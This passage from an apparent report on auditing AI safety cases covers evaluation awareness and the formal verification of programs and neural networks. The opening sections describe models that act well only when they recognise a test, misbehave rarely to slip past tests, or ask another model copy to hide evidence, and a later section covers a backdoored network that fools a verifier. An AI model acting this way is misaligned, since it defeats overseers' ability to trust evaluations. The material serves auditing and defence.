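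The developer can draw new tests from logs of actual use, or test the missing inputs separately and weight the results by how common those inputs are. Otherwise, the safety case should limit its claim to the inputs the tests cover, and the system should reject the rest.

An auditor can look for a mismatch by training a classifier to tell test inputs from logged ones. If the classifier succeeds, the two differ, although the difference may be harmless. Many language models can tell the two apart without special training, which creates a further problem.

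### Models that recognise tests

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it detects a test and badly otherwise. If it detects every test, its record will be as clean as that of a model that always behaves well. A clean record is then equally likely from either model, which means the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a million clean tests can't help distinguish them.

If a model can recognize some of its tests, a record without failures is weaker evidence, but it still counts. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 uses but detects 90% of tests and behaves well on those. It would pass 3,000 tests about 74% of the time, compared with 5% if it detected none. An auditor who began at even odds between this model and one that never misbehaves would end up 57% confident in the one that never misbehaves, instead of 95%. Reaching 95% would take ten times as many tests, and even more if the model is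 best at detecting the tests on which it would otherwise misbehave.

Kaur also points out that if a model settles on a single strategy as soon as it detects an evaluation, the whole evaluation shows only that one choice. Kaur adds that if developers check their tests on a model that has a known flaw but does not detect tests, they will overestimate how well those tests work on a model that does detect them.

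Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues in which nine leading models judged whether 1,000 transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For transcripts of models carrying out tasks with tools, the highest figure was 95%.

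Li and colleagues' benchmark has 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models rated a test transcript as more likely to be a test than a real-use transcript between 76% and 89% of the time, and in each of the three closed model families the newest model did best. More capable models now exist, so current rates may be higher.

These figures measure what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, assuming the models answer honestly. The measurements also have some of the weaknesses described above. To choose up to five of 20 questions for each model, the researchers tried every combination on a fifth of the data. They then scored the model on all the data, which probably raised the results a little. In a separate experiment, the identity of the model that wrote the real-use transcripts explained 11% of the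 variation in scores, so some of the apparent recognition may be a response to writing style.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to a safety case only if it changes the model's behaviour. OpenAI states that such recognition has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. Anthropic withheld full results on Claude Haiku 4.5 from tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. It explained that the model often said it was being tested, and that it did not trust the model's behaviour there to represent what the model would do in a real situation (quoted in Willison, 2025). In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

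The most visible sign of test awareness is a model writing that it may be in a test, but the absence of such statements is only weak evidence that the model is unaware. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained linear probes on six open models. At the best layer of each model, the probe ranked real conversations and prompts from an honesty benchmark correctly more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark contained no sign of awareness. The probe's score for a prompt was also only weakly correlated with whether the model mentioned a test, with correlations below 0.19 at every layer.

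The probe result is uncertain. Heidari and colleagues report only the best of many layers, and some layers did worse than guessing. The benchmark prompts also differ from ordinary conversations in topic and style, which a probe could detect even if the model had no representation of being tested. An experiment on four of the models gives stronger evidence. The researchers pushed the activations towards the "test" side, and most of the four models then wrote more often about being tested, so the direction does affect what those models write.

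Anthropic has measured unspoken awareness of being tested in its own models, beginning with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary by hugobowne, reports that internal evidence suggested the model was considering a possible test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. The evidence was clear in 6.8% of conversation turns and ambiguous in 9.4%. The model mentioned a test in only about 4% of the turns where the evidence was clear.

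A model that recognises a test can look worse in it than it would be in use, as well as better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results from a tool that translates activations into sentences. In one simulated conversation spanning many months, the model supported a dependent user well, while the exchange appeared in the readouts as a "reward-model scoring example". In other transcripts, the readouts indicated that the model had taken the setting for a fake before it complied with a harmful request or took an unauthorised action. Anthropic chose transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, so these cases do not show how common either pattern is.

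Internal evidence can still help an auditor decide which tests to count. If a readout flags 29% of 3,000 tests that showed no failures, the remaining 2,130 give an upper bound of 0.14% on the failure rate. This assumes that the readout misses few cases and that the remaining tests resemble real use. The second assumption is doubtful for severe harms, because extreme scenarios are probably the easiest to recognise as tests, and discarding them leaves mostly mild scenarios.

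A more direct check is to suppress the internal signal and run the tests again. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which suppressing or strengthening the signal changed safety-relevant behaviour. If the model behaves worse, the original record was misleading. If nothing changes, that is some evidence for the record, provided that the intervention removed the model's recognition of the test. Outside auditors can do this only if the developer gives them access to the model's activations. Without that access, they can at least ask for a measurement of how recognisable each benchmark is, which Li and colleagues want developers to report with the results.

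Realistic tests should be harder to recognise, but they are difficult to build. One technique takes a real conversation and replaces the model's last reply with one from another model. Li and colleagues replaced the last nine messages and still found traces of the original model.

Even a model that can't tell when it is being tested could evade tests by misbehaving so rarely that a test of ordinary size would probably miss it. Anthropic checked for this ability by telling Mythos 5.1 to take a harmless action 1% of the time. The model never took the action in 4,000 attempts when the prompt supplied neither random characters nor a procedure for producing them. This is mildly reassuring, although a model that misbehaved less often than it intended would be even harder to catch.

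OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it together with the findings on evaluation awareness. In its June assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the independent evaluator METR (2026) says it could become more concerned if future models showed far less bad behaviour, because those models might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI had reported included attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence.

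METR's concern is that a clean record could be more likely from a model that hides its behaviour than from one that has improved, which would put the likelihood ratio above 1. Suppose a model that had improved would still produce an occasional incident, and so have a clean record only 30% of the time, while a model that had learned to hide its behaviour would have one 90% of the time. The ratio would be 3, and the clean record would count against the developer's claim. Nobody has measured these probabilities. METR says that checking whether models have merely become better at evading monitoring requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing does not provide.

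## Trying to prove or break a mined property

To find out whether a mined property is true, someone has to deliberately look for a violation or try to prove that none exists, because more tests can't reveal a failure they never reach. The procedure, which is much the same for programs and networks, is to state the property formally, fix the domain, search for a counterexample, run a verifier and read its result.

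### From a candidate to a verdict

The function below adds up the first n odd numbers:

```
odds(n):
    total := 0
    step := 1
    repeat n times:
        total := total + step
        step := step + 2
    return total
```

For n = 4, `total` takes the values 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, while `step` rises from 1 to 9. Suppose a tester runs the function for every n from 0 to 10, and a mining tool reports three properties that held before and after every pass: `total` is never negative, `step` is at least 1, and `total` is at most 100.

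Anyone writing a formal statement has to specify what kind of number each variable is. If `total` can be a whole number of any size, it is never negative. But in Java, an ordinary integer wraps round to a negative number past 2,147,483,647, so `total` becomes negative after 46,341 passes.

The input domain matters just as much. The property "`total` is at most 100" is true if n never exceeds 10 and false otherwise, so a developer who wants to rely on it has to show that something prevents larger values of n from reaching the function.

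An engineer looking for a counterexample should start by trying inputs that the tests did not cover, because a single violation makes a proof attempt unnecessary. Here, n = 11 gives 121, which is a violation. For a network, the engineer can run an adversarial attack, which makes small changes to an input to push the output towards a violation.

Candidates that survive the search go to a verifier, which returns one of three results. A proof means the property holds for every input in the domain. A counterexample is an input that violates the property, and the auditor can confirm the violation by running the system on it. "No answer" means the verifier ran out of time or its method couldn't settle the question, so the property may still be true, but the evidence for it is unchanged.

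A true property can fail an induction until a second property is added, as "q is never more than x" did in the division program. Take the claim that `total` is never negative. It starts at 0, and each pass adds `step` to it. The induction assumes that `total` is at least 0 before a pass and must show that it still is afterwards. The assumption doesn't limit `step`, so it allows total = 2 and step = −5, which give −3, and the induction fails. No run reaches those values, but they show that the proof also needs a fact about `step`.

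Adding the second mined property repairs the proof:

```
step:    1 ≥ 1 at the start;  step + 2 ≥ 1 + 2 ≥ 1 after each pass
total:   0 ≥ 0 at the start;  total + step ≥ 0 + 1 ≥ 0 after each pass
```

### Daikon's output in a static checker

Houdini, a tool for Java programs, does this for a long list of candidates. It has a checker try to prove each candidate assuming the others hold, discards those that fail, and repeats until no more fail. It would discard only "`total` is at most 100" from the list for `odds`. But if the list had lacked "`step` is at least 1", Houdini would also have discarded "`total` is never negative". Nimmer and Ernst explain in *Invariant Inference for Static Checking* that one missing property eliminates all the others that depend on it.

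The same researchers tested how many of Daikon's properties a checker can confirm. They inserted Daikon's output into Java programs and ran ESC/Java, which looks for errors such as reading past the end of an array. ESC/Java verified all or most of the properties in the first trials, which *Static verification of dynamically detected program invariants* (Nimmer and Ernst, 2001) describes as preliminary. *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications* (Nimmer and Ernst, 2002) reports a later test on eleven programs of up to 1,031 lines. ESC/Java verified 530 of the 554 properties that Daikon reported, or 96%. The researchers needed another 55 properties, which Daikon had not reported, to rule out all the errors that ESC/Java looks for.

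Most of the 24 properties that failed were true. Ten of them came from `RatPoly`, a program for polynomials. It never stores a coefficient of zero, so Daikon correctly reported that one of its methods never returns zero. ESC/Java's notation could not express that stored coefficients are never zero, and the proof failed without that fact.

The 96% does not estimate how often Daikon is right, because Nimmer and Ernst left out redundant properties and those that ESC/Java's notation could not express. They also extended the weaker test suites, using failed proofs to find what was missing. In the original tests of division in `RatPoly`, for instance, every negative coefficient had a numerator of −1. These choices and the small size of the programs probably explain much of the gap between this result and the 76% false positives that Arvan and colleagues found in large projects.

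Passing ESC/Java's checks is also weaker evidence than a proof, because the checker ignores arithmetic overflow and assumes that every loop runs at most once. On `odds`, it could therefore accept that `total` is never negative in Java, and even that the function never returns more than 1.

The stack class `StackAr` shows another weakness. ESC/Java verified that the method for removing an item returns null exactly when the stack is empty. Staats and colleagues counted that property as false, because the stack can hold null items. Both verdicts can be right, because ESC/Java checks each method on the assumption that the other inserted properties hold, and this proof depends on the property that callers never add a null item. Daikon almost certainly mined that property from tests that never added one. An auditor should therefore list the mined conditions on callers separately and ask what enforces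 each of them.

Even an imperfect checker helps people a great deal. Nimmer and Ernst gave 41 experienced programmers up to an hour to write the properties that ESC/Java needed for a small program. Nobody finished the hardest of the three programs. On the other two, 36% of attempts succeeded without help and 71% succeeded with suggestions from Daikon or Houdini. The quality of Daikon's suggestions depended heavily on the tests:

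| Program | Correct suggestions, tiny test suite | Small test suite | Good test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| `DisjSets` | 65% | 71% | 94% |
| `StackAr` | 54% | 83% | 100% |
| `QueueAr` (the hardest) | 37% | 47% | 74% |

Bad suggestions did little harm, probably because ESC/Java pointed out the ones it could not verify.

### How a verifier bounds a network's outputs

A trained network has no loop that an engineer can reason about by induction, but an engineer can still ask whether any input in a given region produces an unsafe output. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines network verification as this question. A verifier that shows no such input exists has proven the property.

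Gopinath and colleagues' four-neuron network is small enough to verify by hand. It chooses class 1 whenever C is greater than D. Suppose the claim is that it does so for every input with x₁ between 1 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 0.1. The simplest method works out the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron in turn:

```
A = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)               from 0.9 to 3
B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)               from 1 to 3.1
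C = ReLU(0.5 × A − 0.2 × B)     from 0 to 1.3
D = ReLU(−0.5 × A + 0.1 × B)    always 0
```

These bounds allow C to be 0, a tie, so the verdict is "no answer". But no input in the region produces a tie. The lower bound on C combines the smallest A, which requires x₁ = 1, with the largest B, which requires x₁ = 3, and x₁ can't be both.

Splitting the region at x₁ = 2 solves the problem. In the lower half, A is at least 0.9 and B at most 2.1, so C is at least 0.45 − 0.42 = 0.03. In the upper half, A is at least 1.9 and B at most 3.1, so C is at least 0.33. D is 0 in both halves, which proves the claim.

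Modern verifiers use tighter bounds than these, but the faster ones are still less precise. As Geng and colleagues explain, a verifier that approximates each neuron with straight lines can be orders of magnitude faster than an exact one such as Marabou, but may fail to prove a true property. An exact verifier can in principle prove or disprove any such property of a ReLU network by treating each undecided neuron first as on and then as off. Thirty undecided neurons could mean about a billion cases, so exact verifiers often run out of time.

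### Prophecy's shrinking regions

Prophecy, the tool that mines rules about which neurons are on or off, can pass its rules to Marabou. The property Marabou proves can be much narrower than the one Prophecy mined.

For a given digit, Gopinath and colleagues take the rule with the most support. They record the lowest and highest value of every pixel, and of every neuron in the rule's layer, across the training images that support the rule. Marabou then checks, for each of the nine other digits, whether any input within those ranges scores that digit above the given one. If Marabou shows that no such input exists for any of the nine, Prophecy has proven the rule within those ranges. The proof doesn't cover an image with even one pixel brighter than that pixel is in every supporting image.

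If Marabou finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy shrinks the region by fixing the layer's neurons at their values for one supporting image. If that also fails, Prophecy fixes the pixels too, leaving a single image. The proof then has to succeed, because the network already gives the right answer for that image. Gopinath and colleagues say this is why the procedure always finishes. A "proved" property may therefore cover only one image, so an auditor should ask for the region as well as the verdict.

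Marabou proved the rule for the digit 5 over the full region in 15 seconds. This was easy because the rule's condition left only the digit 9 to rule out. In a 20-minute attempt on the rule for 2, Marabou ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3.

The proof can also cover a different output property from the one mined. Prophecy mined these rules from images that the network read correctly, but Marabou can prove only that the network reads an image as a 5, because nobody has a formal definition of a real 5. The same problem arose for a network that estimates the noise from an aerofoil. Prophecy mined a rule for estimates within 0.192 of the true value, but the true value for a new input is unknown. The researchers instead check whether the network's output stays within 0.192 of the range of outputs in the supporting data, and a badly wrong estimate can pass that check.

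An auditor should read the query as well as the result. The text of the Prophecy paper describes the query correctly, but the pseudocode reverses the inequality. Finding no input that satisfies the reversed query would mean that the chosen digit never scores higher than the other one. The reversal is probably a misprint, since the single-image stage could never succeed with it.

### Activation patterns that cover unseen images

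Engineers often verify a network in the neighbourhood of a training image, meaning all the images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount. Such proofs may not cover the images the network will receive in use. The largest difference used in a 2021 verification competition was 0.05, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Geng and colleagues show a test image of a 1 that differs from its closest training image by 0.53. The network misclassifies another image, only 0.2 from the same training image, as an 8, so any neighbourhood large enough to include the test image would also include an error. Geng and colleagues report that neighbourhoods of training images cover 0% of the test images.

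They had more success with activation patterns, the lists of neurons that should be on or off for a given digit. For the digit 1, they mined a pattern at δ = 0.99, which allows each listed neuron exceptions in up to 1% of the training images. Marabou then proved that if an image follows the pattern, the network classifies it as a 1. The pattern holds for 959 (84%) of the 1,135 test images of a 1, so the proof covers those images even though neither it nor the mining used them.

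The verdicts also show how much the choice of region matters. For each region, Marabou checked whether the network could mistake an image for any of the nine other digits:

| Region | Proven | Counterexample | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.2 of one image of a 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Same, and follows the δ = 1.00 pattern | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Same, and follows the δ = 0.99 pattern | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Any image that follows the δ = 0.99 pattern | 9 | 0 | 0 |

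Marabou timed out on the digit 9 in the first region but found a counterexample in the second. The second region lies inside the first, so the property was false in both, and the timeout was not evidence that it was true. For the digits 3 and 6, Marabou also timed out in the first region but proved the property in the second.

The stricter pattern covers fewer images. At δ = 1.00, 99% of test images of a 1 follow the pattern, but the network can still misread images that do. At δ = 0.99, the proof succeeds, but 16% of the ones don't follow the pattern. Geng and colleagues also proved that no image can follow the δ = 0.99 patterns of two different digits. At δ = 1.00, they could construct an image that follows both patterns for any two digits.

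The method did less well on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The researchers took seven images near which a verifier had already found errors. Using patterns at δ = 0.90 and a neighbourhood ten times wider than usual, they obtained proofs for three, and each proof ruled out only one wrong class. Patterns that strict may cover few images, as they did with the digits.

### Proofs from an explanation of the network

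Understanding how a network works can make a proof much shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 copies of a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They could find each model's exact accuracy by trying all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs.

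They then studied the weights and found that the models pay most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. One proof based on this explanation considers only inputs with at most three different numbers and uses them to bound the model's accuracy on all the others. Further simplifications shorten the proof but weaken the bound:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proven, on average |
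|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Shorter proof, using more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, with two more parts simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |

These are proven bounds on a failure probability, not invariants. The 95.3% bound allows the model to be wrong on 4.7% of evenly distributed inputs, although its true error rate is 0.08%. Such a bound depends on the assumed distribution of inputs but not on how an auditor samples the tests.

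The short proofs lose accuracy because the weights contain small irregularities that the explanation leaves out. A proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way, and this worst-case error grows quickly from one component to the next, even if the real effect is tiny. Gross and colleagues call this a key challenge. Their network had only one layer, and the problem will probably be harder to overcome in a network with many.

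More recent work uses general-purpose verifiers to answer questions about a network's internal workings. Hadad and colleagues studied circuits, subsets of a network's components that supposedly produce a given behaviour. To test a circuit, an engineer sets all the other components to zero and checks whether the outputs stay close to those of the full network.

The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. The usual method accepts a removal if the outputs stay close enough on sample images. This method accepts it only if a verifier proves that the outputs stay close for every image in a small region around the samples. It joins the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and the verifier bounds the difference between the two outputs.

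They compared the methods on small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and images for guiding an aircraft along a taxiway (TaxiNet). They made at least 100 circuits for each task with each method, using three sample images per circuit:

| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | GTSRB | TaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components in the network | 72 | 31 | 48 | 8 |
| Faithful across the region, from sampling | 46.5% | 19.2% | 27.6% | 9.5% |
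| Faithful across the region, from the verifier | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average size, from sampling | 16.5 | 12.6 | 28.9 | 5.8 |
| Average size, from the verifier | 19.2 | 15.8 | 29.6 | 6.8 |
| Average time, from sampling | 0.23 s | 0.31 s | 0.11 s | 0.01 s |
| Average time, from the verifier | 50 min | 10 min | 17 min | 3 min |

The verifier's 100% was guaranteed because the search rejects any removal it can't prove safe. More importantly, the sampled circuits often failed on images very close to the samples, so a circuit that matches the network on a few samples is only a candidate, even for inputs that look almost identical. On average, the proven circuits needed at most about three more components than the sampled ones.

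In a second experiment, the researchers stopped setting all the components outside the circuit to zero, since they might never all be zero in use. Instead, they required a circuit to match the network whenever those components took any values that they can reach on nearby images. Circuits found by setting components to zero passed in 38% to 58% of cases, depending on the task, and circuits found by setting them to their averages passed in 33% to 63%. The verified circuits again all passed, but on CIFAR-10 they took 90 minutes each and kept about 66 of the 72 components, which hardly simplifies the network.

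Hadad and colleagues also examined claims that a circuit is as small as possible. A search that removes one component at a time can stop too early. In a toy example, two components cancel each other out, so removing either one breaks the circuit but removing both leaves it working. They also prove conditions under which the one-at-a-time search can't stop too early. If a safety case calls a circuit minimal, the auditor should ask whether the developer tried removing components in groups.

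### Features of language models under paraphrase

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies verifiers to the features that researchers use to explain language models. An auditor might infer a model's intentions from its 20 most active features. That inference is unreliable if rewording a request without changing its meaning replaces most of those features.

They measured the overlap between the features before and after rewording, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. An overlap of 0.37 means that roughly 11 of the 20 features remain. For sparse autoencoders, the average overlap across layers was:

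| Model | One word replaced by a synonym | All earlier content words replaced | Sentence rephrased by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

They also tested transcoders on four of the five models. A transcoder imitates the computation in part of a layer instead of rebuilding the layer's activations. Transcoder features were no more stable than the autoencoder's overall, although they were much more stable on GPT-2. All these figures are upper limits on the worst-case overlap, because another rewording might change more features.

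A low overlap may reflect a change in the model's computation rather than features that misdescribe the model. Replacing a single word changed the next word that GPT-2 predicted in 21% of cases. A dictionary synonym can also alter the meaning of a sentence. Conversely, features that never changed would overlap perfectly but give no information about the model.

Ladner and Althoff therefore also used a verifier to bound the difference between the model's real activations and the version rebuilt from features. On GPT-2, they found that the difference was substantial at every layer and grew in later layers. Loose bounds can't explain this growth, because the largest differences found by adversarial attacks grew too. Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 using the verifier's bounds cut the proven maximum difference by about 90%.

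Even after retraining, the verifier could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive every rewording in the region. More may survive in practice, since the true number lies between the number the verifier can prove and the number that attacks fail to break. Ladner and Althoff attribute the low count mostly to the model's own sensitivity to rewording. That is plausible, but in a safety case an auditor can still rely only on the two or three features proven to survive.

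The proofs also cover less than they seem to. Verifiers can't yet start with every combination of synonyms and follow the possible activations through all of GPT-2, so the researchers ran reworded sentences through the model and built a region around the activations they saw at each layer. The bound is proven for that region, but nobody has proven that the region contains every activation the synonyms can produce.

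### What verifiers can handle now

An annual competition compares the leading verifiers. In the 2025 round, participants had to choose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final tests (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In the latest round, the organisers ran every tool on standard hardware (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). An auditor who receives a proof from an unfamiliar verifier can ask how it performed in the competition.

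Verifiers have no fixed limit on network size, because the difficulty also depends on the region and the property. In the studies described here, the largest networks that a verifier handled as a whole had a few hundred thousand weights. Geng and colleagues' largest digit reader had 1,536 neurons and about 530,000 weights. Hadad and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had between about 110,000 and 215,000 weights, depending on which of the paper's two conflicting layer sizes is right. Their search makes one query per component, and each query took about 20 to 40 seconds on average.

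The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million weights, and Ladner and Althoff could verify it only one layer at a time. They did the same for the features of Llama 3.2 1B, which has more than a billion weights. To combine such results into a proof about the whole model, they would need to show that each layer's region contains everything the previous layer can produce. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the region was about five times too small. They suggest making the regions larger, giving the verifier more time or retraining the model to be easier to verify. For a current frontier model, an auditor should expect at most proofs about small components or narrow regions, and should be suspicious of claims to have proven more.

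A developer may also offer proofs about the ordinary software that loads the model, filters its inputs and acts on its outputs. An auditor should distinguish these from proofs about the network, because they concern code and not trained weights. A proof that this software never makes a memory error is valuable, but it would still hold if someone replaced the weights with random numbers.

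## What a proof covers and what it leaves open

A proof applies to one exact system, one set of inputs and one property. Developers often shorten this scope to a word such as "robust" or "verified", so an auditor should ask which weights the proof concerns, which arithmetic it assumes, which inputs it covers and which property it establishes.

### Reading a robustness theorem

A network is robust around an image if small changes to the image don't change its answer. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, define this for an image x₀ roughly as follows:

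```
Let t be the class that the network gives to x₀.
For every image x whose pixels all lie between 0 and 1
and each differ from the same pixel of x₀ by at most ε:
    (score of t on x) > (score of any other class on x)
```

Their digit-reading network was provably robust for 94.63% of test images at ε = 0.1. Each of those images has its own theorem, with the following scope:

| | What the theorem fixes | What it leaves open |
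|---|---|---|
| Weights | The weights given to the verifier | Any retrained or compressed version |
| Arithmetic | Exact numbers | The rounded numbers a computer uses |
| Inputs | Images within 0.1 of x₀ at every pixel | All other images |
| Property | The answer stays the same | Whether the answer is right |

The theorem covers a narrow set of inputs. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, a change of up to 1, so the theorem doesn't cover the shifted image. The property also doesn't establish that the network's output is correct, because t is whatever label the network outputs. If the network misclassifies a 4 as a 9, a verifier may still prove it robust there, which means that it misclassifies all the similar images too.

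### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest, so the order of operations can affect the result. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues give the example of 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021). In the common 64-bit format, a computer working from left to right gets 0, because 10²⁰ + 2020 rounds to 10²⁰. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 2020.

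Rounding can break even simple properties. SoftSign is a common replacement for sigmoids, S-shaped functions that take more computation. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as its input grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that it can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic.

Jia and Rinard looked for robustness proofs that fail in this way. They took 32 digits and 32 small photographs that the verifier MIPVerify had found robust, and dimmed each image until the proof only just succeeded. They then ran the same network in five ways, using standard software on ordinary processors and graphics chips, and searched for a nearby image that changed the answer. The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. It succeeded in 32 of the 64 cases for the method with the largest rounding errors, and in 8 to 18 cases for each of the other four. MIPVerify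 also rounds its own calculations, so some of its proofs may have been wrong even for exact arithmetic.

These figures don't estimate how often ordinary proofs fail, since the dimming put every image at the edge of what the verifier could prove. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested ordinary images, using a certifier that other researchers had formally verified. It calculates in exact fractions and certifies an image if

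```
margin > L × ε
```

where the margin is the winning class's lead over a rival and L limits how much that lead can change per unit of change in the image. With a margin of 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, for example, the lead can fall by at most 1.5, so the answer can't change.

On three normally trained networks, Murray found no counterexample for any certified test image at the usual values of ε. Counterexamples existed for other images, but only at an ε of about two millionths or less. Murray then altered the weights of the digit network to magnify its rounding errors about a million times. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still passed 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. The same kind of alteration produced at least 204 false certificates (2.5%) on a network for pictures of clothing and 370 (7.9%) on one for small photographs.

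Zombori and colleagues built a digit-recognition network with a hidden trigger that changes its answers. The verifier MIPVerify found counterexamples for 4.38% of test images, the same as for the original network, when the correct figure was 100%. Tiny random changes to the weights either disabled the trigger or let the verifier detect it on most images, but the researchers expect that other attacks of this kind are possible.

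Ignoring rounding is therefore probably a small risk if the developer trained the network in the normal way and nobody could have tampered with it. If the weights came from someone with a reason to cheat, a proof in exact arithmetic is poor evidence. Murray's remedy is to require a larger margin:

```
margin > L × ε + allowance for rounding
```

This version rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. It certified nearly as many correctly classified images as before, except on the small photographs. It certified fewer of those, but measuring the network's actual rounding errors recovered most of the loss.

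The network in the proof can differ from the one in use for more ordinary reasons. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, explain that verifiers usually work on a copy of the network in an exchange format called ONNX. Developers often make the copy partly by hand, and most published work assumes that what is true of the copy is true of the original. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, warn that a mismatch as minor as the padding around an image means the certificate is valid but covers the wrong calculation. An auditor can run the original and the copy on the same inputs and compare the outputs, but this checks only the inputs tried.

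### Faults in verifiers, and certificates that expose them

A verifier is a large program and can have bugs. In a 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou marked every property in a vision transformer benchmark as proven, but those results turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver it relied on.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount this episode and describe a systematic way to find such faults. They trained 26 small networks with 206 planted violations that strong adversarial attacks could not find. Any verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases is wrong. The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 false proofs. Two other leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, reported up to 10 each, depending on settings. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported none, but neither could handle the transformers in the set. All the false proofs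 were for 5 of the 26 networks, so the faults seem to affect particular kinds of layer.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT were wrong for the same reason. Both used a library that assumed two settings of an averaging layer were always equal, which they were not in these networks. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Before that, an auditor who asked for a second opinion from the other verifier could have received the same wrong answer twice. The organisers of the 2025 verifier competition included tests of this kind, as Kaulen and colleagues report, so an auditor can ask how a verifier did on them.

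A better safeguard is a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a small separate program can check. Showing that no counterexample exists is harder than confirming one, but a certificate can reduce the check to arithmetic.

The four-neuron network from the earlier sections gives a short example. The claim was that it chooses class 1 whenever x₁ is between 1 and 3 and x₂ is between 0 and 0.1. In that region, A and B are always on and D is always off. A violation would therefore need z, the total that C receives before its ReLU step, to be zero or less. The network's equations are:

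```
(1)  x₁ − x₂ − A = 0
(2)  x₁ + x₂ − B = 0
(3)  0.5 × A − 0.2 × B − z = 0
```

The certificate consists of three multipliers, 0.5, −0.2 and 1. Multiplying each equation by its number and adding the results cancels A and B:

```
0.3 × x₁ − 0.7 × x₂ − z = 0
```

But x₁ is at least 1, x₂ is at most 0.1 and z is at most 0. The left side is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.07 = 0.23 and can't equal zero, so no violation exists. Finding suitable multipliers may take a verifier a long time, but the checker only has to multiply and add. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) gives the general form of this argument.

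If a neuron could be either on or off, the certificate splits into two branches, each with its own multipliers. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), the checker first confirms that the certificate starts from the original question, then works through every branch. If rounding led the verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails at one of the branches. The main drawback is the certificate's size, because the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025).

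The auditor now has to trust the checker instead of the verifier. This is an improvement because proving a whole verifier correct would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), whereas researchers have already proven a checker correct. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. The proven checker uses exact numbers but is slower.

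Even a perfect checker confirms only that the proof establishes the property given to the verifier. If that property was stated for a network with exact arithmetic, the checker will accept a correct proof, but the network in use can still violate the property because of rounding. Murray's work has a different gap. A proof assistant has checked the theory, given some standard assumptions about matrices, but a separate, unverified Python program issues the certificates.

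### Assumptions about everything around the network

Verifiers have long used a family of networks called ACAS Xu as a test case. The networks advise an aircraft on avoiding collisions, based on five measurements such as the distance and relative angle of another aircraft. One standard property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

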